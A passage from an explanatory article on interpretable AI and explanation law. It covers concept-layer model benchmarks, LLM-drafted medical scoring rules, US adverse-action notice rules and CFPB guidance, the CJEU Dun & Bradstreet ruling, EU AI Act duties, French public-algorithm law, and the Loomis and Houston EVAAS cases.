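On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with an average of 57.8% for six other models of similar size. It beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but trailed the other four, including OLMo 2 at 67.3%. The developers, who report all of these results, say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

The instruction-following version did worse in comparison, averaging 33.6% on six tests, while five similar models averaged 45.4% and Llama 3 reached 55.4%. All the models in these comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

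Results from smaller models were more encouraging for Guide Labs. The researchers trained these models with and without the concept layer, over a range of computing power that spanned a factor of about 1,000. The layer shifted performance by a small, roughly constant amount, and the measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. Nobody has yet shown that this continues up to the size of the leading models.

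### Rules written by a language model

For some decisions, a language model can help without making the decision itself. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use one to write a set of explicit rules for predicting medical outcomes:

1. Software summarizes the training data and looks for features that seem to predict the outcome.
2. The language model suggests relevant medical knowledge and cut-offs, based on what the features mean.
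3. Using both, it writes a first version of the rules as ordinary program code.
4. Software tests the rules and reports errors, and the language model responds with small edits to the code.
5. The software keeps a record of the valid versions and selects one by criteria set in advance.

The finished program is either a branching set of questions or a point score, with conditions such as "age is at least 65" or "systolic blood pressure is below 90". It classifies patients without the language model. Xu and colleagues report that it predicted about as well as leading methods on several medical datasets, including UK Biobank. It did particularly well when there were few patients or the outcome was rare.

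The language model has the same role here as the search in CORELS. Nobody has to understand why the model proposed a cut-off of 65, because doctors can judge the cut-off itself and auditors can test the rules on every relevant case. The model's written reasoning for a rule doesn't have to be faithful, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the rule is right.

When hospitals change what they measure, the language model revises the existing rules instead of starting again. A reviewer can compare the old and new code line by line, which can't usefully be done with the weights of two neural networks.

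A knowledgeable person still needs to review the rules. A language model's medical knowledge might keep out a pattern like the one that made asthma look protective, but it could also introduce a plausible mistake that the data are too sparse to expose. Explicit code can also be hard to follow. If the language model keeps adding exceptions to fix errors, the program could become as hard to follow as the list of 10,000 rules, so a hospital that wants a white box algorithm should also limit its length.

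## What the law requires to be open to review

Neither US credit law nor EU law requires a lender to use a white box algorithm. They require instead that particular people can find out particular things about a decision. Most of the duties are of four kinds:

- giving the person affected the reasons for one decision
- explaining to that person the logic behind it
- keeping records of how the system ran
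- letting an authority or court inspect the system

A lender can do one of these well and still fail at the others. For example, a letter that truthfully cites a missed payment gives a reason but not the rule.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to tell applicants why they were turned down. Congress strengthened this duty in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that gives examples of useful reasons, including a recent change of employment and an "already over-extended financial situation". These are close to the new job (J) and high debts (D) in the loan model.

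Regulation B requires a notice with specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official comments on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

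The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. A lender may not use a model for a credit decision if the model is too opaque for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to confirm that they are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders not to tick reasons on the regulation's sample form unless they were the real ones.

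The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its own enforcement. It also objected that much of the old guidance went beyond the statutes, but did not give either circular as an example. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

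In the one report of a replacement, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026, with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The announcements on the CFPB's website on December 2 did not include it. Liput may have mistaken the 2022 circular for a new one, since the description fits it so closely.

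The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars. Other federal regulators can still enforce it, and applicants can sue. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but notices are not among the three main areas of change that Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* lists.

One of the three does matter to auditors. Under the amended regulation, ECOA does not support claims of disparate impact, which is when a neutral rule harms one group more than another. In an earlier example, the loan model refused 10% of applicants born in the country and 30% of those born abroad. On the bureau's new reading, that gap alone would not break the Act. (Choosing a proxy in order to discriminate still would.)

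*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also cover those two activities. Seeing the data would help an applicant whose file lists a missed payment that never happened, but it would not reveal a mistyped threshold in the algorithm.

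### Whether the notice should mention the debts

Under Regulation B, the lender might write this to the applicant with 5 points, who has a missed payment and high debts:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reason is that you missed a payment in the last year. We learned this from a report by the credit bureau named below, which did not make the decision. You can get a free copy of the report from the bureau and dispute anything in it that is wrong.

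(A real notice also has a standard paragraph about discrimination and the address of the agency that supervises the lender.)

This version leaves out the debts, which contributed 2 of the 5 points in the lender's score. But the missed payment was a sufficient reason on its own, and the regulation does not specify whether a factor that made no difference can be a "principal" reason.

The official comments accept several methods of choosing reasons from a point score, and describe two. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who only just qualified, and the other uses the average among all applicants. In the loan model, the people who only just qualify have 2 points, all of them from high debts. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the figures are:

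| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who just qualify | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| High debts | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New job | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Compared with people who barely qualify, this applicant is worse only on the missed payment, so the notice names only that. Compared with all applicants, she is 1.5 points worse on the missed payment and 1 point worse on debts, so the notice could name both. These two differences are the SHAP values for her score. The lender can send either notice, so the regulation does not settle whether to name debts.

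Leaving the debts out better fits the purpose of the law. According to a Senate report quoted in the 2022 circular, the reasons let people improve their credit status, or correct a mistake if the lender acted on bad information. Naming the debts could mislead this applicant about how to improve her credit status. A lender that does mention them should add that lower debts would not have changed the decision, although the regulation does not require this.

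A cautious lawyer might still list both, because leaving out a principal reason breaks the rule, while listing an extra factor that the model scored probably does not. Listing everything is also more helpful to the applicant with 6 points, who needs more than one fact to change.

Both methods in the comments require a separate score for each factor, which a neural network does not have. The comments also allow other methods if the results are substantially similar. But a neural network has no factor scores to compare the results with, so a lender that uses SHAP has to argue by analogy.

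### What Europeans can learn about the logic

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading European ruling on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

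The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found in 2019 that CK had not received it. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a Vienna court had to work out exactly what the agency owed her, and it appointed an expert. The expert's list was demanding:

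- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and the agency must give one even if its calculations are complicated.

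The Court of Justice also ruled that providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough to comply, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A complete trace of a neural network's decision would therefore fail the legal test as well as the philosophical ones. The loan model's rule might pass, since it fits in one plain sentence.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result. The lender could write to the applicant who scored 5 points: "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved your loan. Lower debts would not have changed our decision." In the letter, the lender would also have to tell her which of her personal data the model used. A European explanation must therefore include her debts even though they made no difference, while an American notice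 can leave them out.

Lawyers disagree about what the judgment requires companies to disclose. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) is subtitled "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it", while Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) concludes that companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. The judgment is closer to CMS's reading, because the Court quotes official guidelines under which companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The Court rejected sending a complex formula alone, but it did not rule that a person can never have the formula, and it left the Vienna court to decide what would satisfy CK's request.

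The judgment does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. CK can see her own data and her credit profile, and the agency has to explain why its real result differed from the one it sent her. But the Court did not give her a right to other people's scores for comparison, so she might not be able to tell if the agency invented a simple and plausible rule.

That check falls mainly to an authority or a court, and under the judgment they also decide disputes over trade secrets. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person asking may see. Secrecy may therefore limit what CK learns, but Dun & Bradstreet can't decide that alone. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business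 secret, but the Court held that a country can't fix the result in advance.

The GDPR right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may still not apply if the lender's staff really weigh the score against other evidence.

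### Records and inspection under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes part of that gap. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organization makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an employee makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR would still govern a fully automated refusal.

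The Act's other duties are mostly owed to companies and authorities. Under Article 13, a high-risk system has to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it properly. In lending, this duty is owed to the lender, not the applicant, and good instructions may be enough to meet it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The provider and the organization using the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, though banks keep them under the rules for financial records. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but the Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It does not explicitly require a credit log to include the model version, the original inputs or the definition of "income",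 though an auditor might need any of these to replay a decision.

In the US, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A lender that doesn't treat the model version as part of that information could comply and still be unable to say which version of its model it used for the decision.

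Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after other tests and audits have proved insufficient. The authorities must keep what they see confidential, so a provider can't refuse an inspection by citing trade secrets.

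Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the amendment came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, move from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives August 2, 2028. The delay's effect on Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on high-risk systems, is less clear. The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the classification rules apply.

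The Act may also not cover the simplest white box algorithms. Its definition of an AI system requires the ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The loan model is probably not an AI system under the Act if a credit committee chose its points by hand. It might be one if a learning algorithm chose the same points, even though the applicant would get the same score and refusal.

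### Algorithms that a French authority cannot explain

French law comes closest to banning opaque systems, though only for decisions by public authorities. In 2018, the Constitutional Council conditionally upheld a law that let authorities make more individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC).

Among other conditions, the authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the main points of how the algorithm works. If it can't disclose the working principles without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. A person can appeal, and the authority can't rely only on the algorithm to decide the appeal.

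The Council also required the authority to control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. It concluded that the authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the authority controls and validates the changes.

How much this rules out is debatable. A neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, so the Council's last conclusion does not exclude it. But the authority would still have to explain in detail how the network treated a particular person, and a list of SHAP values would be a weak explanation. A separate French decree is more specific. When a decision is based on an algorithm, the authority must on request provide the data processed and their sources, the parameters and any weights as applied to the person's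 situation, and the operations carried out. If a public lender used the loan model, it would have to provide something like the seven-line trace. An authority using a network with millions of weights could hardly comply in a form anyone would understand.

### Secret scores in American courts

American courts have no general rule like the French one, and two well-known cases about secret scores had different outcomes. Both depended on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

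In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS scores before sentencing him. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The court noted that he could check the facts behind the scores, since they came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

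The court did limit how judges can use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor. Any report containing them must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how they classify minority defendants. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

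In terms of the loan example, Loomis could check M, D and J but not the 3, 2 and 1 points. He might have found a typing error in his record, but neither he nor the judge the warnings were meant to protect could have seen an error in the formula.

In the Houston case, the city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a commercial statistical system that used students' test results to estimate each teacher's contribution. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could proceed to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverified scores.

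A readable formula alone would not have solved the teachers' problem. The scores depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's data could change other teachers' results. To check one score, a teacher would have needed the program and the data on all the other teachers.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin court treated the score as one piece of evidence among several, while the Houston teachers could lose their jobs mainly because of theirs. Neither court had to follow the other, and the Houston ruling was not a final judgment. Still, it is odd that the teachers got further by asking to check the calculation than a man facing prison did. The Wisconsin court's answer also depends on judges being able to give a score the right weight without knowing how it was calculated.

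Neither court forced a company to reveal its secret. The Houston judge reasoned that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret alone. Under the French rule, the company also keeps its secret, but the authority can't base decisions on the secret algorithm alone. An agency can avoid this problem by buying or building a white box model that it is free to publish.

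### Which duties a post-hoc explanation can meet

The duties differ in how much they require someone to know about the model:

| Duty | Is a post-hoc explanation enough? |
|---|---|
| Give the principal reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Yes, if the lender can show that the reasons are accurate |
| Explain the procedure and principles applied (GDPR) | Sometimes, if it correctly describes which data counted and what would have changed the result |
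| Explain the algorithm's role and the main elements of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Probably |
| Explain in detail how an algorithm handled a case (French authorities) | Doubtful for a large neural network |
| Keep logs and evidence of past decisions (AI Act, Regulation B) | No, this requires records |
| Let a person or expert verify a score (the Houston case) | No, this requires the calculation and its inputs |

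Among post-hoc explanations, the result of rerunning a model with a changed input is safer evidence for a notice or a GDPR explanation than a SHAP value. If a lender reruns an application without the applicant's missed payment and the model approves it, the lender can truthfully report that result even if nobody can read the model's rule.

The main legal disagreement is over what happens when a lender can't establish the reasons for a model's decision. Under the strict view, stated in the withdrawn 2022 circular, the lender may not use the model. The text of Regulation B supports this view because it has no exception for complicated technology. The opposing view is that a lender complies if it uses a recognized explanation method in good faith. The official comments give this view some support by accepting more than one way of choosing reasons from a score. But the comments are about which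 true factors to list, and a lender whose explanation methods contradict each other can't know whether the reasons in its notice are accurate, whichever method it picks.
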